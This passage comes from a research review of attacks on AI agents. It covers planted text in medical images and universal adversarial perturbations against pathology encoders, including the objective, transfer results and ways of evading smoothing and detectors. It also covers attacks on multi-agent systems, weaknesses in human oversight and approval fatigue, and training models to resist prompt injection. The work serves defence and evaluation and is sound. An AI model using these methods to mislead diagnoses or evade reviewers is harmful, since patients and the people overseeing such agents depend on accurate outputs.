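In a larger experiment, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026, *Coupled or Independent?*) found the reverse. They built an agent that decides whether a photograph of a skin lesion shows cancer. One tool finds similar photographs in a reference collection, and a VLM uses them to make the diagnosis. The researchers added faint text with the wrong diagnosis to 344 photographs. The medically trained LLaVA-Med gave wrong answers that stayed stable across repeated runs in 48% of cases, compared with 40% for the general model Qwen2.5-VL. The false text also shifted the features of two biomedical image encoders further towards its meaning than those of the general CLIP encoder. These comparisons cover only two VLMs and three encoders, so they are not conclusive, but they don't support the idea that medical training is enough protection.

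Tools made the agent more vulnerable to false text than the VLM was on its own. Without false text, balanced accuracy was 74% for the VLM alone and 77% for the agent. With false text, it fell to 38% for the VLM alone and 25 to 27% for the agent. The false text caused the search for similar photographs to return misleading examples, which the VLM then received along with the text itself.

The order of the steps affected how often comparing the tool's answer with the VLM's could expose an error. With only two possible answers, the tool and the VLM agree whenever both are wrong, so the comparison misses the error. When the agent searched with the whole photograph, shrinking it left the text too small for the encoder to read reliably, and both were wrong in 35% of cases. When the agent cropped the photograph to the lesion first, the text remained large enough to read, and both were wrong in 55%.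 A pathology agent that enlarges a region could make small writing legible in the same way.

Cropping helped when the text was in the margin of the photograph, because it removed the text before the search. Both parts of the agent were then wrong in at most 9% of cases. Software that discards blank glass might remove a pen note beside the tissue, though it would leave writing on the tissue.

Paul and colleagues also tried a text detector, which flagged 83% of the altered photographs and 5% of the clean ones. It would be less useful on pathology slides, where writing is normal. Even a perfect detector would flag about 1,200 of every 10,000 slides, and only 24 of those would have a wrong note under the 2% assumption.

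## Small pixel changes that corrupt pathology image encoders

False labels and logos mislead a model because it can read them, and a person looking at the slide can usually read them too. An adversarial perturbation contains no words to notice. It can also interfere at an earlier stage, in the patch encoder that turns tiles of tissue into numerical features.

### One encoder under many products

Training a tile encoder takes a huge collection of slides, so most developers reuse an existing one. *DARE* (2026), a paper on slide classification, calls this the dominant approach and gives two examples, one built on the encoders CONCH and UNI and the other on PLIP. *An Asynchronous Federated Learning Platform for Lung Adenocarcinoma Grading via Foundation Models and Structural Pruning* (2026) uses UNI2 to grade lung cancer. PathAgent selects tiles with PLIP, and SlideChat uses CONCH. Whole-slide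 encoders also depend on tile encoders, because they all start from tile features, as Marza, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) point out in *THUNDER*, a comparison of 23 encoders.

Suppose a hospital buys a tumour detector, a grading tool and a report-writing agent from three companies, and all three products contain the same encoder. An image that corrupts the encoder's features can mislead all three products, and their agreement would falsely reassure the doctor. Anyone can obtain the weights of several popular encoders through the model library Hugging Face. An attacker may therefore have the exact encoder used in a commercial product, even if the company keeps the rest of the product secret.

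### One pattern for every tile

Earlier attacks in pathology, such as those in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022), mostly targeted particular images or models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, looked for a single pattern δ that would corrupt any tile:

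$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{x\in D}\cos\big(E(x),E(x+\delta)\big),\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Here *D* is a sample of tiles, *E* is the encoder and ε limits the change to each pixel value. The cosine is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Minimising it makes the features of the altered tile as unlike the original's as ε allows. The attacker does not need diagnoses for the tiles or access to the classifier or language model that a product adds to the encoder. Computing one pattern took about 13 minutes on a desktop computer.

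The main test used 7,180 tiles of bowel tissue from 50 patients. A simple classifier, trained on features from unaltered tiles, assigned each tile to one of nine tissue types. The researchers made the pattern using the encoder UNI2-h and tested it unchanged on the other encoders. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | Used to make the pattern | Original tiles | Altered tiles |
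|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | Yes | 97.4 | 12.3 |
| Virchow2 | No | 97.2 | 25.5 |
| Prov-GigaPath | No | 96.4 | 48.7 |
| CONCH | No | 95.6 | 78.9 |

Random guessing among nine types would score about 11%, so the features from UNI2-h had become almost useless to the classifier. Random noise of the same strength had a negligible effect on the main group of encoders, which means the damage came from how the changes were arranged, not from their size.

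Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern transfers because all these encoders learn to focus on cell nuclei. The pattern's small dark shapes resemble scattered nuclei and may disrupt every encoder in a similar way. The researchers also see a grid in the pattern that matches how most of the encoders divide an image. The grid cannot fully explain the transfer, because the pattern also worked on KimiaNet and CSCO, which have a different design. On one set of lung and bowel tiles, it reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 46.9% with KimiaNet and from 83.1% to 20.0% with CSCO.

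The pattern also worked on tissue from other sources, lowering accuracy on tiles of six tumour types from The Cancer Genome Atlas by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points, depending on the encoder. The preprint, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), had reported a drop of about 20% for all the encoders. The published paper describes the altered bowel tiles as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but reports clear visual changes in the Atlas tiles. Its only evidence on visibility is example pictures, and it does not test whether pathologists would notice the changes.

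Choosing a more robust encoder may not help much. Marza and colleagues attacked each encoder directly and measured how far its F1 score fell. This score combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale of 0 to 100. Virchow2 did best but still lost 33.6 points on average, and in Wang and colleagues' test, a pattern made on another encoder reduced its accuracy to 25.5%. CONCH, which was trained on images with text, held up far better in Wang and colleagues' test, but encoders trained this way tended to do worse against direct attacks. One possible reason for this difference is that encoders trained on images alone mostly resemble one another more than they resemble those trained with text, so a pattern made on one group may transfer less well to the other.

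A universal pattern does not let the attacker choose which wrong answer the classifier gives. The classifier spread its probability across the other tissue types, and the spread differed between encoders. An attacker who wanted a cancer reported as healthy would need a different method. *When Background Matters* (2026) describes an attack that changes image and text together and transfers between medical VLMs. In one example, the attack changed a report of a possible brain tumour to a report of a normal scan. The paper's case study covers a skin lesion and a brain scan, so it does not show how well the attack would work on pathology slides.

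### Patterns for one tile, one tissue type or all tiles

Wang and colleagues compared the universal pattern with two more specialised ones. All three attacks used UNI2-h, and accuracy without an attack was 97.4%.

| Pattern | What the attacker must know about the tile | Accuracy on tiles used to make it | Accuracy on new tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-specific | The exact image and its correct label | 0.0% | 95.0% |
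| Class-specific | The tissue type | 1.4% | 29.8% (same type) |
| Universal | Nothing | 14.1% | 12.3% |

A patch-specific pattern always works on the tile it was made for but has almost no effect on others. An attacker who already has the patient's file can get around this limit by using a program to compute a new pattern for each tile. The universal pattern suits an attacker who cannot examine the images first, such as someone who plants software that alters every slide on its way to the archive.

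The two specialised attacks also require the classifier, because they work by making the correct label less likely. A universal pattern made with this objective transferred less well than the one based on cosine similarity. Attacking the features directly therefore makes it easier to damage products whose other parts the attacker has never seen.

### From damaged tiles to a wrong answer about the slide

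A product that combines thousands of tiles might average out errors in individual ones. The lung-cancer system, for example, summarises a slide as

$$z=\sum_i a_i h_i,$$

where *h*<sub>i</sub> are the features of tile *i* and the weights *a*<sub>i</sub> reflect how much attention the system gives each tile. Suppose the weights add up to one. If each tile had a random, independent error, most of the errors would cancel out in *z*. A universal pattern behaves differently. In Wang and colleagues' plots, the features of altered tiles collapsed into a tight cluster. If they all moved to the same point *c*, then *z* would equal *c* for every slide, whatever the weights. Averaging would not remove the damage, though it would not increase it either.

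The researchers tested the effect on SlideChat, a whole-slide assistant, by adding a pattern to the tiles it receives. Its overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6% on oestrogen-receptor status, which helps doctors judge whether hormone therapy is likely to work against a breast cancer, and from 70.4% to 61.2% on progesterone-receptor status.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the disruptions "accumulate" at slide level, but their results show only that the damage persists when tiles are combined, not that it grows. They made this pattern with direct access to CONCH, SlideChat's own encoder. A pattern made with direct access to UNI2-h had cut tile accuracy by 85 percentage points. Here the overall score fell by 5 points, which looks more like partial protection than accumulation, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

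The small overall drop may also understate the damage. In Chen and colleagues' original results, SlideChat scored only 17 to 25% on three of the seven SlideBench-BCNB tasks, so those scores had little room to fall. If the seven tasks count about equally, the two receptor tasks account for nearly four-fifths of the overall drop, and scores on the other five fell by less than two points on average.

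The large drop in accuracy on oestrogen-receptor status is also hard to interpret. Most breast cancers are receptor-positive, so a model could score well by answering "positive" nearly every time. If SlideChat did this, the pattern may have changed how often it answered "positive" without destroying any real ability to predict receptor status from the tissue. Running the model on blank tiles would help to show how much of its original accuracy came from the slide. Laboratories normally determine receptor status with a separate stain, which would limit the harm from a wrong prediction.

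### Smoothing the image

Smoothing blends each pixel with its neighbours, which removes the finest detail. This weakens the universal pattern because the pattern changes sharply over short distances. Smoothing largely restored accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests.

The cost is a blurred image. The researchers express it as a loss of numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how fine a detail a microscope can resolve. Their three filters left an effective NA of about 0.123, 0.049 and 0.025. By the standard formula for the smallest visible detail,

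$$d=\frac{\lambda}{2\,\mathrm{NA}},$$

green light with a wavelength λ of 0.55 micrometres gives limits of about 2.2, 5.6 and 11 micrometres. Many cell nuclei are less than 11 micrometres across, so the strongest filter would blur them away, and even the mildest would remove some of the texture inside them. The test also favoured smoothing because telling fat from muscle takes less detail than grading a cancer.

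Wang and colleagues call this loss clinically unacceptable. Software could smooth only the encoder's copy and show the pathologist the sharp original, but smoothing would still remove detail the encoder might need.

Smoothing also fails against an attacker who expects it. The researchers included the filter in the calculation, much as Pintore and colleagues imitated the software that prepared an invoice page. This steered the search towards broader changes that survive smoothing. Despite the filter, the new pattern reduced accuracy severely on UNI2-h and substantially on the six other encoders tested.

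Robustness tokens, a more elaborate defence, did worse. These are extra inputs that developers train to stabilise an encoder's features. They hardly affected accuracy on clean tiles, but they raised accuracy under attack only from 12.3% to 14.4% on UNI2-h and lowered it from 48.7% to 10.0% on Prov-GigaPath. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) makes encoders less sensitive to differences in staining and scanning between hospitals, but this does not guarantee protection against an attacker, who chooses changes to do the most damage.

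### Attacks on several agents working together

Some systems divide the work among several agents, which might catch one another's mistakes. In *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a system in which a main agent plans the work and six specialised agents do tasks such as detecting objects. The system answered 5,984 questions about everyday photographs, and a further test used charts. They cite WSI-Agents, a system for examining slides, but did not test it or any other pathology system.

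The researchers attacked the system's inputs, the messages between agents and the agents' reasoning. They measured attack success only on questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. The system was most vulnerable when its agents alternated between reasoning and acting.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Altered image | 57.7% | 41.8% |
| Altered image and question | 60.8% | 43.2% |
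| Agents made to wait for one another | 65.0% | 49.0% |
| False steps added to the reasoning | 78.3% | 65.0% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the most fragile part. But inserting false reasoning steps requires access to the inside of the system, so an attacker who can change only a slide file is limited to the first attack. Both models are also old. The altered images contained added text or visible edits, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of faint noise.

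The agents often failed together, which is the most relevant finding for pathology. When attacks on the inputs succeeded, several agents gave the same or compatible wrong answers in 58.8% of the errors. Paul and colleagues found something similar in their skin-lesion agent when it cropped the photograph first. The search tool and the VLM were both wrong in 71% of the cases where at least one was, partly because the VLM relied on the tool's results. Without the similar photographs that the tool supplied, both were wrong in 38% of all cases, down from 55%. Ordinary blur and compression did not make the agent's errors detectably worse than those of the VLM alone, so the problem seems to depend on the misleading words.

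*The Model Knows Better* (2026) examines medical systems in which every agent reads the same patient record. The attacker adds a misleading passage to the record rather than altering an image. Pathology agents that share one encoder would probably also fail together under a universal pattern, but none of these studies tested that.

### Who could alter the image file

Wang and colleagues list several places where an attacker could alter a slide image before it reaches the model: the scanner, the hospital's image archive, cloud storage and the web portals through which doctors send slides for a second opinion. The attacker would need to be an insider or to have broken into one of these systems. Wang and colleagues also suggest that someone could build the pattern into glass slides or coverslips during manufacture. This is much less plausible than tampering with files, because it would require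 very fine fabrication and access to the supply chain, and the paper does not demonstrate it.

Even an attacker who can change the file faces difficulties that were absent from the experiments. In the SlideChat test, the researchers added the pattern after the software had cut the slide into tiles, so the pattern lined up with every tile. Someone altering the stored slide would have to guess where the software will cut it and at what magnification. Compression and resizing might also weaken the pattern. The published accuracy figures are therefore probably too high for an attack on a stored slide, unless the attacker can allow for these steps.

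An attacker with this much access could more simply produce a chosen false diagnosis by replacing one patient's slide with another's, and the image would look genuine because it is a real slide. The universal pattern is more useful for disrupting many cases at once without being noticed.

A digital signature would stop many of these attacks. The scanner's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the analysis software checks the signature before opening the file. Changing even one pixel changes the fingerprint, so a smaller perturbation does not help the attacker. The signature must also cover the patient's identity, or someone could swap two correctly signed files.

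The table compares this check with rescanning the glass slide, which Wang and colleagues recommend when a hospital suspects an attack. The results in the signature column follow from how signatures work and assume the attacker does not have the key.

| Where someone adds the pattern | Does the signature check expose it? | Does a new scan remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Archive or network | Yes | Yes |
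| Portal for second opinions | Yes, if the sending laboratory signed the file | Yes, if the glass is available |
| Scanner, before signing | No | Only on a different scanner |
| Glass slide or coverslip | No | No |
| Analysis software, after the check | No | No, because the software alters the new file too |

Routine file conversion creates a further weakness, because compressing a slide or changing its format breaks the original signature even if nobody has tampered with it. The conversion software then has to check the old signature and add a new one, so an attacker who controls that software can sign an altered image.

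To decide when to rescan, Wang and colleagues trained a detector to recognise their patterns. Its larger version caught 99.78% of altered tiles and wrongly flagged 0.48% of clean ones. A clean slide with 10,000 tiles would therefore produce about 48 false alarms, so a hospital would have to set a threshold for the number of flagged tiles per slide. An attacker who put a universal pattern on every tile would easily exceed that threshold, but one who altered only the 40 tiles containing a small tumour might stay below it. The researchers did not test the detector against someone trying to evade it.

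If the new scan also triggers the detector, Wang and colleagues recommend scanning a reference slide known to be clean. An alarm on that slide suggests that the problem is in the scanner; otherwise, it is more likely to be in the patient's glass slide.

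## How much a person working with the agent catches

Signatures and repeat scans can expose an altered slide, but not an agent's misreading of an unaltered one. Hospitals rely on a pathologist to notice such a misreading, since the pathologist remains responsible for the diagnosis. Makers of web agents similarly rely on the user to stop a wrong purchase or a leak of private data.

### Ways to involve a person

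Someone buying a kettle through an agent can approve every click, or only actions with serious consequences, such as the payment. They can also watch the agent, take over the browser when something goes wrong, and then hand control back. Or they can leave the agent alone and check the result, though the money may be gone by then. A pathologist also usually reviews a finished result, but can correct a draft report before anyone acts on it.

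Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, combines these methods (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The user first edits and accepts a written plan. While the agent works, the user can take over the browser at any time, and the agent can ask for help when it gets stuck. Developers label each type of action according to whether the user could undo it. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. At the end, the user can review the steps that led to the answer.

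A filter that decides which actions need a person's approval can miss harmful ones. *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that an obviously critical action, such as opening the camera, is more likely to trigger a request for approval than one whose danger depends on the context.

### Sharing a task with a web agent

CowPilot, a browser extension, highlights the agent's next step and carries it out after five seconds unless the user objects. A user who objects can do some steps by hand and then press a button to resume the agent, which receives a record of what the user did. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of imitation websites.

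| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 |

With GPT-4o, people did only 15.2% of the steps, and success nearly doubled. The lead of six percentage points over a person working alone is less certain, because it amounts to fewer than two of the 27 tasks. With the much weaker Llama model, people did almost half the steps and completed fewer tasks than they did alone, so a poor agent may hinder the person using it.

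The step count also leaves out the effort of watching the agent. A user who performs one step still has to judge six others, with a few seconds for each. Three of the paper's authors acted as the users, and they knew the system and had good reason to pay attention. They usually stepped in when the agent repeated an invalid action or did something plainly wrong, such as opening the list of customers to find an order, but a misled agent may do neither.

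Mozannar and colleagues replaced the person with a second language model. They used 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions may require web searches, files and code. The agent, Magentic-UI, completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each task. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. However, the simulated user also supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent gave none, which may explain some of the gain. The success rate was 42.6% with a simulated user that had no plan but ran on a stronger model than the agent.

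Mozannar and colleagues call these gains a lower bound, because a real user can step in without being asked. But a real user may be distracted, or know less than the written plan contains. Help on request works only when the agent detects a problem, and an agent that has accepted a planted instruction as part of its task has no reason to ask.

### Whether people notice a misled agent

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested how well people supervise an agent on manipulative pages. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, doing eight others. Every task contained one of 16 dark patterns, and nobody told the participants what the study was about. They could pause a recording, or skip it if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

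Participants avoided ten of the dark patterns more often when supervising the agent than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. The avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80% for boxes the site had ticked in advance, and fell from 40% to 25% for optional registration that looked compulsory. Only about 11 people saw each pattern in each condition, so one person's choice changes a rate by about nine percentage points.

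Operator probably accounts for much of the avoidance seen when a person supervises it. When it ran unsupervised, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With a person supervising, avoidance was 91 to 100% on those 11 patterns but 25 to 82% on the other five, which were also the hardest for people working alone. An agent that asks for help is therefore likely to hand people the cases that they also find difficult.

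Supervising the agent also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised that the bags might be too small only after returning to the site. Participants often avoided a dark pattern without recognising it because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions.

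The study did not include planted instructions, which may be easier to notice. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a user might see the malicious pop-ups and messages in VPI-Bench and intervene.

Many users would probably not watch the agent work. Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 people to run three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium prices. Many said they would normally run such tasks in the background, and one said that constant watching "defeats the whole purpose". Half saw no need to approve adding an item to the basket, though several wanted to approve payments.

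The participants also varied in how closely they checked the results. One read all the code and screenshots, another only glanced at each result, and several investigated only if something looked wrong. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't getting the aquarium's prices from its official website but trusted the answer anyway. People who wait for a suspicious result would miss an attack like Zenity's on Comet, where the agent sent away the user's files and still gave the expected answer.

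### Approval as a habit

The best data on approval requests come from programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users skip the requests by approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give the agent greater freedom.

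A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because 97% or more of the requests may have been safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no harm. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured.

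Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier that Anthropic built to replace manual approval blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results when it made the classifier the default, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. Low stakes don't explain the drop within sessions as easily, because the stakes were the same throughout. The experiment is weaker evidence about web agents, whose users may find "pay £30 to this shop" easier to judge than a computer command.

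Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but 3% of its individual requests. With a plan, the user makes one decision about the whole task, whereas individual requests repeatedly interrupt the work. However, Magentic-UI's users often edited plans to reflect personal preferences, so a rejected plan is not necessarily dangerous. Users also approve a plan before the agent opens any page, and a planted instruction may take effect only after that approval.

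### Wrong advice in pathology

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output over their own correct judgement. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues measured it in 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists (*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, 2024). The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images again with an AI system's estimate. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

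The percentage of tumour cells matters because DNA tests need enough of them to work. Below the 25% threshold used in the study, a test may miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold.

Participants switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of the 560 estimates made with its help. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, which gives the study's automation bias rate of about 7%. The AI still improved the estimates, reducing the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

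The 7% is a share of all estimates made with AI help, including those where the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. If the advice had been wrong for five of the 20 images, 140 estimates would have involved wrong advice, and the 38 reversals would be at least 27% of the cases where a reversal was possible. But no group repeated the task without AI, so some reversals may be ordinary variation between two attempts at a difficult estimate.

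Time pressure made reversals more serious but not more frequent. They occurred in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition, with an average error of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same experiment again to see how far the advice pulled each estimate. They modelled the final estimate as a weighted average,

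$$F=(1-w)\,I+w\,A,$$

where *I* is the expert's independent estimate, *A* is the AI's and *w* is the weight given to the advice. The fitted weight on the advice was 0.44, rising from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. By this formula, an expert who would have said 20% and sees the AI suggest 40% would answer about 29%, which is enough to cross the threshold. A count of reversals misses smaller shifts that stay on the same side.

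The experts moved towards the AI's advice even when it was poor, though less strongly than when it was good. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, and on average the experts were more confident with the AI than without it. A doctor's confidence in a report produced with AI help is therefore weak evidence that they checked it independently.

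The result roughly matches research in other medical fields. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review in which wrong advice overturned correct judgements in 6 to 11% of cases, and a meta-analysis in which faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. Their own system counted cells and made ordinary errors without being attacked. Unlike a pathology agent, it did not write reports or argue for a diagnosis.

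### Attacks a reviewer cannot see

Even an attentive reviewer may be unable to detect an attack from the ordinary view of a page or slide. The table lists what the interface would have to show for them to detect it. The last column is an inference from how the attacks work and would need testing with real users.

| Problem | What the reviewer normally sees | What the interface would have to show |
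|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a file or web page | An ordinary page | The text the agent received, with any passage missing from the displayed page marked |
| A font that displays 17 where the file stores 71 | An account number ending in 17 | The number the agent will pay, beside the page and the supplier record |
| An altered picture of a kettle | An ordinary listing | The user's requirements beside the chosen kettle and its competitors |
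| An instruction stored in the agent's memory | A harmless page | The stored record the agent used and the page it came from |
| A pen note outside the enlarged tissue | Tissue without writing | The whole slide, and the region behind each finding |
| A universal pattern on a slide | A slide that may look normal | The result of a signature check or a new scan |

If the agent's input is displayed, a reviewer can read text that was previously hidden. An adversarial perturbation can still escape them, because the changes may be too small to recognise even in the exact image the model received. The reviewer then needs something else to compare with the agent's output, such as the user's original request or a second scan.

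The agent's explanation is a poor substitute, because it may be based on the same misreading. Rosbach and colleagues' interface marked the cells the AI had detected and gave reasons for its estimate, yet experts still followed wrong advice. More information can also divide a reviewer's attention. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* had to follow the agent's written plan and its actions at the same time, and some of Magentic-UI's users found its text too long. An interface that highlights only the differences between the page, the agent's input and the proposed action would give the user less to read.

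### What remains after review

Suppose a share *e* of an agent's outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones. If the reviewer approves every correct output, the share of all outputs that are wrong and still get through is

$$e\,(1-0.7)=0.3\,e.$$

Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of wrong outputs. With an error rate of 10%, 1,000 outputs include 100 wrong ones, and the reviewer approves 30 of them. With an error rate of 90%, the reviewer approves 270 wrong outputs and only 100 correct ones, so 73% of the approved outputs are wrong. The higher rate is realistic for pages under attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports average compromise rates above 90% for adaptive attacks, which an attacker refines against the defence in place.

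The calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch any error. Suppose instead that the reviewer cannot detect a share *d* of the errors, because the same page or slide misleads both the person and the machine, and catches 70% of the rest. The share that gets through is then

$$e\,\big[d+0.3\,(1-d)\big].$$

| Share of errors the reviewer cannot detect | Wrong outputs left per 1,000, at 10% errors | Wrong outputs left per 1,000, at 90% errors |
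|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 270 |
| 20% | 44 | 396 |
| 50% | 65 | 585 |
| All | 100 | 900 |

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Together, the two checks would still have missed 110 dangerous commands.

An attack can raise both numbers in the formula by making the agent wrong more often and its errors harder to see. A company whose staff catch 70% of an agent's ordinary mistakes therefore cannot assume that they would catch 70% of successful attacks. A hospital also cannot estimate the catch rate from how accurately its pathologists work without the agent, because the agent's report may change their judgement.

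## Defences and how they hold up against attackers who know them

People miss many of the errors that reach them, so developers also try to stop attacks earlier. They train the model to ignore planted instructions, screen its input with detectors, and limit what the agent can do even when an attack has misled it. Any of these defences can look strong against a fixed set of known attacks, but adaptive attacks, which are refined against the defence in place, are a harder test.

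### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude on simulated web content that contains injections, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The model earns a reward when it resists an injection, which strengthens that response.

This training needs a steady supply of effective attacks, which OpenAI generates with an automated attacker it described in December 2025. A language model writes an injection, a simulator shows how OpenAI's browser agent would respond, and the attacking model revises the injection and tries again. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that succeed. The attacking model may find weaknesses before outsiders do because it can see the agent's reasoning, which they normally cannot, but the agent learns only from attacks that this model can invent.

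The table shows how well recent models resist injections and how many attempts the attacker had. The results come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in a second article, those for Opus 4.8 as a coding agent. The other results come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

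| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding agent | 1 | 7.0% (2.1% with safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
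| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan | 1 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | Gray Swan | 15 | 43.9% |

Results from different tests are not comparable. As a coding agent, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts, while the newer Opus 4.8 failed to resist 7% of single attempts, perhaps because it faced a stronger attacker. The kind of agent also matters, since Opus 4.6 was far more vulnerable when operating a screen than when writing code.

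If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.031)^k,$$

or about 38% for 15 attempts. The measured rate was 20%, so the attempts were not independent. Probably some test situations are much harder to attack than others. Results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, follow the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, where independent attempts would have reached 99%.

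Repeating a failed attack on one target therefore brings diminishing returns, but an attacker can try other targets. If an attacker sent one invoice containing malicious instructions to each of 1,000 companies whose agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, about 31 of the agents would follow them at the benchmark's single-attempt success rate.

Anthropic published the comparison with its competitors' models, so independent results are useful. Gray Swan's own tracker, described in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, gives the probability that a model succumbs across 15 different attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%) did best, with Claude models close behind. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, at 94.3%, so a developer's choice of model can matter a great deal.

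Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions, so the injection scores do not measure every weakness. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Haiku 5.5 was less resistant to attacks than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating graphical interfaces.

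### Whether training can remove the problem

Anthropic's browser agent has become much more resistant to attacks in the company's own tests. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quotes an attack success rate of 23.6% across 123 test cases for the first trial version without protections. For a later version, the rate was about 1% against an adaptive attacker allowed 100 attempts in each test environment. With Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

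If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet, a score of zero would still be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers also look for situations that the test left out.

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that prompt injection can ever be fully prevented. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Security researcher Bruce Schneier considers prevention impossible in general but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

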